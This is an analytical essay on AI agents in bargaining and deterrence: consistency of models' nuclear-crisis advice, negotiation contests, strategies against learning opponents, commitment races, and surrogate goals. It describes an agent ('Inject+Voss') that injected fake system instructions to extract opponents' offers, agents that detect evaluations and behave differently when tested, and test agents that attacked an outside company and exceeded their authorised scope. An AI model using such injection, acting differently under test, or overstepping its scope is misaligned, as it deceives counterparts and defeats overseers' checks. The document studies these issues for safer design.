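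In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms had produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning had produced 0.37. Shrivastava and colleagues treated scores above 0.25 as a sign that two answers differed in substance, and all five models gave answers that differed this much. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could also alter the advice, even at a setting that removes randomness from a model's answers. For most of the models, rewording could cause more inconsistency than randomness did.

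The largest study of this kind, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

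In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but the share that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Their answers often changed when Jensen and colleagues simply asked again.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers across the five runs |
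|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

DeepSeek and GLM recommended nuclear options most often and were also the least consistent. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78% came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, most often recommended actually using nuclear weapons, in 1.9% of its answers.

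An opponent could anticipate some of the variation. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% when they advised Pakistan and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The added sentences about threats to national survival and possible nuclear strikes had less effect, raising the rate by at most eight percentage points.

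The benchmark has many more observations than the tournament but a much simpler task. Each prompt was a single multiple-choice question with no opponent who could respond, and Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. When they reran a small sample of the escalation prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

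### Strategy or inconsistency?

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the tournament, its actions matched its signals more often than either rival's did, but in the benchmark it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 21% of the escalation prompts. A model that acts as it signals within one game might therefore still play quite differently if the same game started again.

Payne did not replay the same position many times, so his results cannot show whether Gemini's swings were a strategy. Gemini's output described them as one, but another run might have produced a different action with an equally confident explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high consistency in the benchmark doesn't answer the question either, because it is a different model and faced a different task.

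A model that uses unpredictability as a strategy varies its behaviour to influence an opponent. It should seem dangerous when the opponent resists and calmer when the opponent complies. A merely inconsistent model varies for reasons unrelated to the opponent, such as random sampling or the wording of a prompt. It may be just as alarming, but the opponent cannot make itself safer by complying.

Replaying a crisis could separate the two. A researcher would run the same position many times after the opponent has complied, and many times after it has refused. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the runs after a refusal. If it also attacks in 5% of the runs after compliance, then with the payoffs from the game of chicken, the opponent should concede whenever the chance of attack after a refusal is above 22%, as it is here. If the model attacks in 20% of the runs after compliance, that threshold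 rises to about 35%, and the opponent should hold out.

An owner would need these figures too, and could not get them from a handful of trials. Estimating a 20% chance of attack to within five percentage points takes about 250 runs. The estimate holds only for the model and prompt tested, since a new version or a slightly different description of the crisis could change the odds. A language model's inconsistency is therefore a poor substitute for a lottery with stated odds.

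## Bargaining agents and opponents that learn or test

Most AI agents that bargain will negotiate over money. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use them to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). A failed commercial negotiation does far less harm than a war, and the same parties often negotiate again.

A commercial threat has to be more believable than a nuclear one to work, because the disaster is smaller. If the target loses 30 instead of 100 when a deal collapses, and still loses 10 by conceding, its critical risk rises from 18% to 50%, so a slight doubt about the other side's temper will not make it concede.

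Repetition also makes ordinary threats easier to believe. In the original game of chicken, a sane threatener would punish defiance only if doing so won at least five later contests. If the threatener also loses 30 when a deal collapses, one later win is enough. A firm that signs hundreds of contracts a year can reasonably expect one, so it relies less on chance or madness to make its threats credible.

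### Do aggressive agents get better deals?

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Federico Bianchi and colleagues introduced a test platform called NegotiationArena and found that a model could win substantially more often by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2, which newer models have since replaced. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues later ran similar games with more advanced models and found that each settled into its own way of bargaining, so an opponent who knows which model it faces can predict some of that model's behaviour.

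For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a much larger competition, which eventually covered more than 180,000 negotiations. Entrants from dozens of countries each wrote instructions for an agent, which then negotiated against all the others. Some negotiations were only about the price of a chair. Others, between a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Another model scored the instructions from 0 to 100 for dominance and for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

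The table shows what their analysis of the first 120,000 or so negotiations implies for agents at the two ends of each scale.

| | Warmth of 100 instead of 0 | Dominance of 100 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreeing on a price | 73% instead of 55% | no clear difference |
| Points earned per negotiation over several issues | about 259 more | no clear difference |
| Points earned per completed deal over several issues | about 61 fewer | about 41 more |

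Warm agents got slightly worse terms but closed many more deals. The agent "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, had instructions to lie, bluff and issue ultimatums. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, and did well at both reaching deals and getting good terms. Coldness seems to have been the problem, since dominance alone did not reduce the number of deals.

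These differences are averages, and warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in results. Entrants also chose their own instructions, so the warm ones may have been better in other ways. Each negotiation stood alone, so an aggressive agent could not benefit or suffer from its reputation.

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) avoided the problem of self-chosen instructions by assigning emotions to agents. Buyers and sellers were each neutral, angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, and they bargained over 350 real products. The five models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Angry buyers reached a deal in only 0.39% of their negotiations, compared with 15% for neutral buyers and 29% for happy ones. These rates are low partly because half the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. Excluding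 these negotiations would at most double the rates.

Sellers conceded more to angry buyers, cutting their prices by about 13% of the retail price per round, compared with about 6% for neutral buyers. But angry buyers kept refusing, and 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection. This is an example of the assurance problem, because a seller who gives way to such a buyer usually still gets no sale.

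The instruction for anger included resisting "aggressive discount requests", which makes sense for a seller but not for a buyer, and this might have distorted the buyers' behaviour. But Luca and colleagues got similar results when they gave the agents only the name of the emotion.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell real possessions on their behalf, with no human intervention once trading began. The agents agreed 186 deals in the real market, and Anthropic ran three parallel markets for comparison. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for it paid an estimated $0.56 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

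The choice of model had a clearer effect. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also finds that a model's capability determines how much of the available value it realises in supply-chain bargaining. An owner may gain more from a better model than from a more aggressive one, although threats would probably work better elsewhere than in a friendly market among colleagues.

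### Evidence on erratic manner

None of these experiments compared an erratic agent with a steady one. The best evidence that an erratic manner helps in bargaining comes from research on people. *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (2013), by Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues, reported three experiments in which negotiators who alternated between anger and another emotion won larger concessions than those who were consistently angry. People facing the alternating negotiators felt less in control of the outcome, which helped explain why they conceded more.

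*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites other research on people suggesting that anger wins concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. That fits the critical-risk formula, since someone who would lose more from a failed deal should concede at a lower risk of failure. The paper leaves open whether an AI agent would gain by starting warm and then becoming dominant, or the reverse.

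An erratic manner may therefore work on a person who encounters it once, but an opponent that encounters it hundreds of times can ignore it and tally the outcomes.

### How a learning opponent responds

A no-regret learner is an algorithm that in the long run does at least as well, on average, as it would have done by always taking the single best action. One simple version tracks how much each action would have earned so far and takes the better ones more often, without modeling its opponent's character.

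Suppose such a learner is the target in the game of chicken, with the payoffs as sums of money and the same demand arriving again and again. Conceding always loses it 10. If the threatener punishes 20% of defiances, each defiance earns the learner

0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12

on average, so it comes to concede. If the threatener punishes only 15%, the average is −6.5, and the learner comes to defy. Furious messages change neither figure. A threatener that seems mad but punishes 15% of the time will end up facing constant defiance, while a polite one that punishes 20% of the time will get its concessions.

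But a learner has to observe about 620 defiances to distinguish these two threateners' punishment rates, 15% and 20%, with a 5% chance of error either way. The threatener that punishes at 20% loses an average of 28 each time it is defied, compared with 10 for giving way. Opponents learn higher punishment rates much more quickly.

| Punishment rate | Defiances needed to tell it from 15% | Threatener's extra loss compared with giving way | Later concessions needed to recover the loss |
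|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 620 | 11,160 | 558 |
| 40% | about 31 | 1,116 | 56 |
| 100% | 2 | 180 | 9 |

These numbers give only a sense of scale, because a real learner shifts its behaviour gradually instead of running one test and then deciding. They still reverse part of the earlier case for low odds. A lottery at stated odds lets the threatener punish less often if the target believes the announcement, but if the target believes only what it has experienced, the threatener does better to start by punishing every defiance. It could lower the rate later if punishing mistaken defiance became too harmful, but it would have to keep the rate safely above 18%.

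### Why steady commitment exploits learners

Michael Littman and Peter Stone's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* (2001) describes a simple strategy, called "Bully", for exploiting an opponent that learns. It finds the opponent's best response to each action Bully could take, then keeps playing the action that gives Bully the highest payoff against that response. In the game of chicken, Bully always drives straight, and the learner comes to swerve. Bully needs to know the opponent's payoffs. It also needs an opponent that adapts, because it crashes every time against a driver who never swerves.

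Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved a more general result in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Under mild assumptions, a player facing one no-regret learner can always earn at least its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would get by publicly committing to its best strategy before the other side moved. That strategy may include a lottery. In any game where the learner has only two actions, no method can earn more than this in the long run. This limit is obvious in the game of chicken, because the Stackelberg payoff of 10 is also the highest payoff in the table.

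A player can sometimes do better than it would by committing to a strategy if the learner has three or more actions and is "mean-based", meaning that it relies on each action's average record. The player can build up a good record for one of the learner's actions, then change its own behaviour and gain while the learner's averages are still out of date. This result is the closest in the theory to an argument for unpredictability. But the player gains by planning its changes carefully, and an agent that changed course at random would get the timing right only by chance.

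The trick also fails against a learner with no swap regret, meaning one that could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with some other action. Deng and colleagues show that a player cannot get more than its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner.

The guarantee has limits too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the player earns less than its Stackelberg payoff. The player may also not know which commitment is best. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which, against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed to find out grows exponentially with the number of actions. Neither limit matters much for a simple demand that the other side can only accept or refuse.

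William Press and Freeman Dyson found a strategy in 2012 that exploits learners while making many of its moves at random. They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Their "extortion" strategies look only at the previous round. One of them cooperates with these probabilities:

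| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. An opponent that raises its own score therefore raises the extortioner's by three times as much. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it about 1.91 points per round and the extortioner about 3.73.

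The opponent cannot predict each move, but the probabilities never change, and an opponent that knew them exactly would still earn most by cooperating. The strategy requires a long game with no known end and an opponent that pursues only a higher score. An opponent that recognises the extortion can defect until the extortioner offers better terms, as a responder in the ultimatum game can refuse an unfair split.

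### Testing a copy before the negotiation

The target also takes losses while it learns from real encounters. If the threatener punishes 20% of the time, a target that defies 620 times loses 1,240 more than it would have by conceding. A target with access to a copy of the agent could run the same encounters in simulation, even before the first real negotiation, and pay only for the computing.

A target can test an agent to measure how often it carries out its threats instead of guessing. Suppose an owner tells its agent to rage and threaten but never to walk away from a deal. A target might at first see a 25% chance that the agent is serious and concede, because its critical risk, the highest risk at which it should still hold out, is 18%. If the target then defies the agent in 15 realistic test runs and the agent never walks away, the target can be 95% confident that the agent walks away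 less than 18% of the time, so it should hold out.

The same tests help a threatener that does punish often enough. They confirm a punishment rate of 40% quickly and one of 100% almost at once. They can also show whether the agent leaves targets alone once they comply. Testing therefore does the most damage to bluffs and to agents that punish regardless of what the target does.

Many current models may be fairly easy to characterise this way. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) finds that language models generally lack varied, humanlike bargaining strategies and often favour the same side whatever the scenario. Some invented attractive outside offers to strengthen their position. A target might believe such a claim once, but it would stop being persuasive if the agent repeated it in test after test.

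### What tests can miss

The target may have access to an agent's model but not to its instructions. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, "The Art of the Deal" and "Therapist 2.0" were the same model with different prompts, so testing the model without those prompts would have revealed little about either agent. Instructions do not always stay secret, though. Another entrant, "Inject+Voss", sent messages that looked like system instructions, asking opposing agents to list their offers from first to last and promising that it would not see the answers. Many agents complied, and "Inject+Voss" became one of the best at claiming value, although its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

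An owner can also change the model or its instructions after the target has finished testing. Some behaviour appears only in rare situations. In the crisis simulations, for example, GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline. A target that never simulates the last hour before a contract expires may not learn that the agent would walk away at that point.

The hardest problem is an agent that behaves differently when it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, but not as well as people.

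An owner who wanted to exploit this would make the agent fierce in tests and mild in practice. The owner loses nothing when the agent punishes a simulated target, so ferocity in tests is easy to fake, like a leader's anger. An agent that was mild in tests and fierce in practice would be useless for deterrence, because the tests would encourage targets to defy it. A target that suspects a trick should therefore be more sceptical of ferocity in tests than of mildness.

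These limits leave some doubt about how the agent will behave, but mainly for the opponent. The owner knows the agent's instructions, controls its updates and can run more tests than anyone else. Making the agent equally unpredictable to its owner adds no bargaining advantage, and the owner has to bear the extra accidents.

### Where hiding a choice pays

In many contests, a firm should want to hide its agent's next move. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, a firm that values a contract at 100 and always bids 60 will lose to a rival that learns this and bids 61. Keeping the bid secret is enough if the auction happens once, but if rivals can study past bids or test a copy of the agent, the firm may also need to vary its bids at random.

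A buyer can tell a supplier how often it inspects shipments without revealing which ones it will inspect. Suppose the supplier gains 10 by sending a faulty shipment that nobody inspects and loses 40 if the buyer catches it. Cheating stops being profitable once the buyer inspects at least 20% of shipments at random. But if the buyer inspects every fifth shipment on a fixed schedule, the supplier can cheat on the other four. The buyer should therefore announce the rate and have a program decide at random whether to inspect each shipment, so that even a supplier who knows the whole policy can't predict the next inspection.

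In pure conflict, an opponent can exploit even a small habit. If a security agent can guard only one of two equally valuable warehouses each night, it should choose between them at random, with equal odds, so that a thief succeeds half the time wherever he goes. The thief would then learn nothing useful by testing the agent. A language model that simply picks a warehouse each night won't necessarily choose them equally often. If it guards the first one 70% of the time, a thief could discover this with about 60 test runs, then rob the second and succeed 70% of the time.

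## When both sides use such agents, and what could replace them

If a stubborn agent helps one firm, its rivals will want one too. Suppose two owners each secretly choose between an ordinary agent and a stubborn one that never yields. The payoffs are those of the original game of chicken: 0 each if both agents are ordinary, 10 for the stubborn agent's owner and −10 for the other if only one is stubborn, and −100 each if both are. The owners are therefore still playing chicken when they choose which agent to send.

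### The game between owners

Let *x* be the chance that the other owner sends an unyielding agent. An owner who also sends one expects

10(1 − *x*) − 100*x* = 10 − 110*x*,

while an owner who sends an ordinary agent expects −10*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 10%. Below 10% the unyielding agent is the better choice, and above it the ordinary agent is. In the mixed equilibrium, each owner therefore sends an unyielding agent 10% of the time.

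Both owners use unpredictable agents in 1% of encounters, and those encounters end in disaster. Each owner averages −10 × 0.1 = −1, whereas both would average 0 if they always used ordinary agents. Over 100 encounters, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Agents that hold out only some of the time don't improve this result. If an agent holds out in half its contests, each owner sends it 20% of the time instead of 10%, and disasters still happen in 1% of encounters.

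An owner who visibly and irreversibly sends an unyielding agent first gains 10 without a disaster, like the driver who throws out his steering wheel. But both owners want to be first. Suppose news of a commitment takes time to arrive, so that when both rush, their commitments cross 5% of the time. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Rushing against a rival who also rushes is then worth

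0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = −5,

while waiting loses 10. Rushing against a rival who waits is worth 10, compared with 0 for waiting too. Each owner therefore does better to rush whatever the other does. Both average −5, and disaster is five times as common as when they chose in secret.

### The pressure to commit before learning

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this trap in general terms. An agent that chooses actions only for their expected consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and will yield to any credible threat unless it fears for its reputation. It can therefore gain a lot by committing itself before it learns what others have committed to.

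"Before" here refers to what the agent knows, not to clock time. An agent that works out that its opponent will never swerve is in the same position as a driver who has seen the other driver throw out the steering wheel: it must swerve or crash. Learning about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies, but disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

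The two rules can produce considerably different splits. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units, and one of them can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 62.5 to the system without the limit. If each system insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 112.5.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems could foresee this and still rush to commit, because they would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each benefits from committing sooner. The owners in the example above have the same problem. Both can foresee an average of −5, but each still does better by rushing.

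Another objection is that costly fights are rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and that some systems may have less reason to fear retaliation. A further objection is that a system foolish enough to join such a race would be too foolish to do harm. He hopes so but would not count on it. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

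*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent AI could avoid these races, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposed scheme might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair offers at random has a similar effect. An agent that considers 50 units fair would accept the other side's demand for 62.5 about 80% of the time.

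### Speed, shared faults and unknown odds

People also get into commitment races, but AI agents make some of the dangers worse. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, studied the military version of this problem, partly through a wargame. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The wargame predates today's language models, so it is better evidence about fast automated forces than about any current agent.

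According to the article on the wargame from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, machines will have to deter people and one another, and people will have to deter machines. Like the learning algorithms described earlier, these machines may not respond to an erratic manner as a worried diplomat would.

In the earlier crisis example, ten rounds brought a 26% risk of disaster. Leaders have time to reconsider if each round takes a day, but if each takes a second, all ten may be over before anyone has read the first alert. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of such "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Nobody can stop two hostile states the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that competitive pressure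 could make governments feel they must hand control to machines anyway.

Using many copies of one agent creates a different danger. A firm's 100 human negotiators will rarely all lose their tempers on the same day, but 100 copies of one agent could all react badly to the same unusual message. Even if the average number of failures were no higher, they would happen all at once, when they would do the firm the most harm.

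The danger is greater if both sides use the same model. In the game between owners, each side's agent holds out 10% of the time. Both hold out in 1% of encounters if they do so independently, but that figure could rise to 10% if the same trigger affects both.

Owners may also misjudge their agents. Suppose both owners believe that an erratic agent holds out half the time, so they send it in 20% of encounters. If it actually holds out 80% of the time, each side holds out in 16% of encounters, and disaster occurs in about 2.6% of them instead of the 1% the owners expected.

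Owners also have little reason to consider harm to others. If each disaster costs outsiders 500, a 1% disaster rate means outsiders lose an average of 5 per encounter, while the two owners together lose only 2. If the owners had to split the cost of this damage equally, each would lose 350 in a disaster instead of 100. Each would then send an unyielding agent only about 3% of the time, and the disaster rate would fall below 0.1%. The owners would also be better off, with an average loss of about 0.3 each instead of 1, because each would face fewer unyielding agents.

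An owner who wanted an uncontrolled agent would be asking for behaviour that developers have so far treated as a defect and tried to remove. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. In September, press reports said that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

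### Proportionate responses announced in advance

The simplest alternative is to announce a smaller threat instead of a ruinous one. Suppose the threatener can impose a penalty that takes 25 from a target that holds out, but loses 5 itself by doing so. The target would end up with 10 − 25 = −15, so it does better to concede and lose 10. Winning a later contest is worth 20 to the threatener, so punishing now makes up for the loss of 5 if it has at least a 25% chance of winning one such contest.

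If the target defies by mistake 5% of the time, this threat is worth

0.05 × (−15) + 0.95 × 10 = 8.75

to the threatener. The lottery with a 20% chance of disaster was worth 8.1 under the same conditions. The smaller penalty is slightly better and carries no risk of disaster.

This solution requires a suitable penalty, which may not exist. An opponent with a lot to gain may also accept a modest penalty. And proportionate responses can escalate if the two sides measure harm differently. If each side thinks every blow it receives is 20% worse than the sender intended, and replies in kind, the blows double after four replies and are about six times as large after ten. Two fast agents could get that far in seconds. The owners could prevent this by having their agents return only four-fifths of the harm they perceive, so that each blow is slightly smaller than the last.

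### Giving threateners a harmless target

Another approach accepts that threats will happen and tries to make them harmless if carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob demands money from Alice and threatens to kill her. Alice deliberately adopts a new goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes she would mind the sphere as much as her own death, he can threaten to make one instead. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

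Alice may still give in to threats as often as before. Baumann wants this, because if the change made threats less profitable, Bob might punish her for it, and he would target her life rather than the sphere. If the change made threats more profitable, it would attract more of them. Threateners must also believe that Alice has the new goal, and it must come up rarely enough not to distract her in ordinary life. An AI system has an advantage here, because its developer could build in the goal from the start and a threatener might be able to verify it.

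Making the two threats equally attractive is difficult. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who knows better than the target how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. If he would lose much less by carrying out the harmless one, the new goal may encourage him to make a threat he would otherwise have avoided. If he would lose more, he may keep threatening the original goal.

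Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would be equally bad for the threatener to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn its own money. They wanted a model to give in to both threats equally often.

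A simple instruction worked badly. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, worked best. A three-step method came close. The model detected a harmless threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

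These results show that developers can make at least older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, respond as intended. They don't show that threateners would switch to the harmless threat, because no opponent in the experiment could choose which threat to make. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to instruct them not to. The researchers also note that an ordinary threat may involve a third party that the harmless one leaves out, so it is unclear how the agent should respond.

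Surrogate goals do not protect against brinkmanship. Someone who makes a threat can aim it at the harmless surrogate goal, but a false alarm or a collision at sea does real damage whatever goals the victim's agent has.

### Making the clash itself harmless

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises the idea. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no owner worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. In the paper's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. The table shows the payoffs when both commissions have armies.

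| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country could instead send only its leader to make the demand, but if only one country did this, the other could invade it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that both parliaments tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting demands as if they led to war, with a payoff of −3. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert just as often. But when both demand it, the countries get 1 each instead of −3.

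In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war would break out in one case in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know those odds, though, because the change helps whenever there would have been a war and otherwise makes no difference.

For this to work, the instructions must be visible and binding, and each side's instructions must apply only if the other side adopts them too. Otherwise one country could send its army against an undefended neighbour. Each parliament would also like to replace its commission with one that always makes demands, because a clash no longer hurts the country and the other commission, which still treats a clash as war, would tend to back down. Each side therefore has to check that the other has not appointed a tougher commission.

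Some later proposals rely on other kinds of commitment. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would, but replace a clash with an outcome better for both sides if the opponent's program will do the same. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers promises that the other side can check afterwards, such as a promise to disarm.

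Chicken has no spare moves like sending only the leader. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a way round this for owners who can make binding payments. The agents play chicken with tokens, while the owners commit to a compromise in the real dispute whatever the result. If one agent holds firm and the other gives way, the owner of the agent that gave way pays the other owner 10. If both hold firm, each owner pays 100 to an outside investor, who has bought the right to this money in advance.

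If both tokens hold 1% of the time, the investor's right is worth 0.01 × 200 = 2. The owners share that price, which raises their average payoff from −1 to 0. When both tokens hold, the owners owe the investor a debt instead of crashing.

The investor must have no influence over how the agents play, and the agents must not learn the price beforehand, since they could infer from it what the investor expects them to do. The scheme suits firms better than nuclear powers, which could hardly pay each other sums equivalent to losing a war. Owners may also disagree about which of several improvements to adopt. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, payments created more opportunities for improvement but tended to make it harder to choose among them.

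### Can opponents push a predictable agent to its limit?

A defender of unpredictability can still reasonably reply that opponents can push a fully predictable agent up to its known limit, much as rivals beat a restrained GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games.

Suppose an agent tolerates encroachments up to some limit. An opponent gains whatever it takes below the limit, but loses 5 if it crosses it. If it knows the limit is 5, it takes 5. Now suppose the limit is secret and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. An opponent that tries to take an amount *s* expects

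*s*(1 − *s*/10) − 5(*s*/10) = 0.5*s* − 0.1*s*².

This is highest when *s* is 2.5, so secrecy halves what the opponent tries to take, even though the limit still averages 5. If the opponent lost 30 by crossing the limit, it would take nothing.

However, when the limit is secret, an opponent that tries to take 2.5 crosses it a quarter of the time, and each crossing causes a clash. If the owner could announce a limit of 2.5 and stick to it, it would lose 2.5 every time but have no clashes. That is better unless the owner loses less than 2.5 in a clash. Firmness therefore answers the objection when the owner can make a low limit believable.

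Deterring small encroachments is difficult if the only punishment is a large one, because nobody expects a war over something trivial. Small penalties for small encroachments are easier to believe. The agent should also keep a running total, or an opponent could take a small amount on ten separate occasions without ever crossing the limit. Firmness works best for limits that both sides recognise. If both agents firmly defend the same ground, their owners are back in the game of chicken.

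If a firm limit isn't believable, the owner can publish a probability of punishment that rises with the size of the encroachment, as in Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game.

An opponent with a copy of the agent could also discover a fixed secret limit by testing. If the limit were between 0 and 10, the opponent could find it to within 0.1 in about seven trials by halving the range each time. The owner could prevent this by having a program draw a new limit for every encounter. The opponent could then learn only the odds from testing, and since those odds are the deterrent, the owner might as well publish them.
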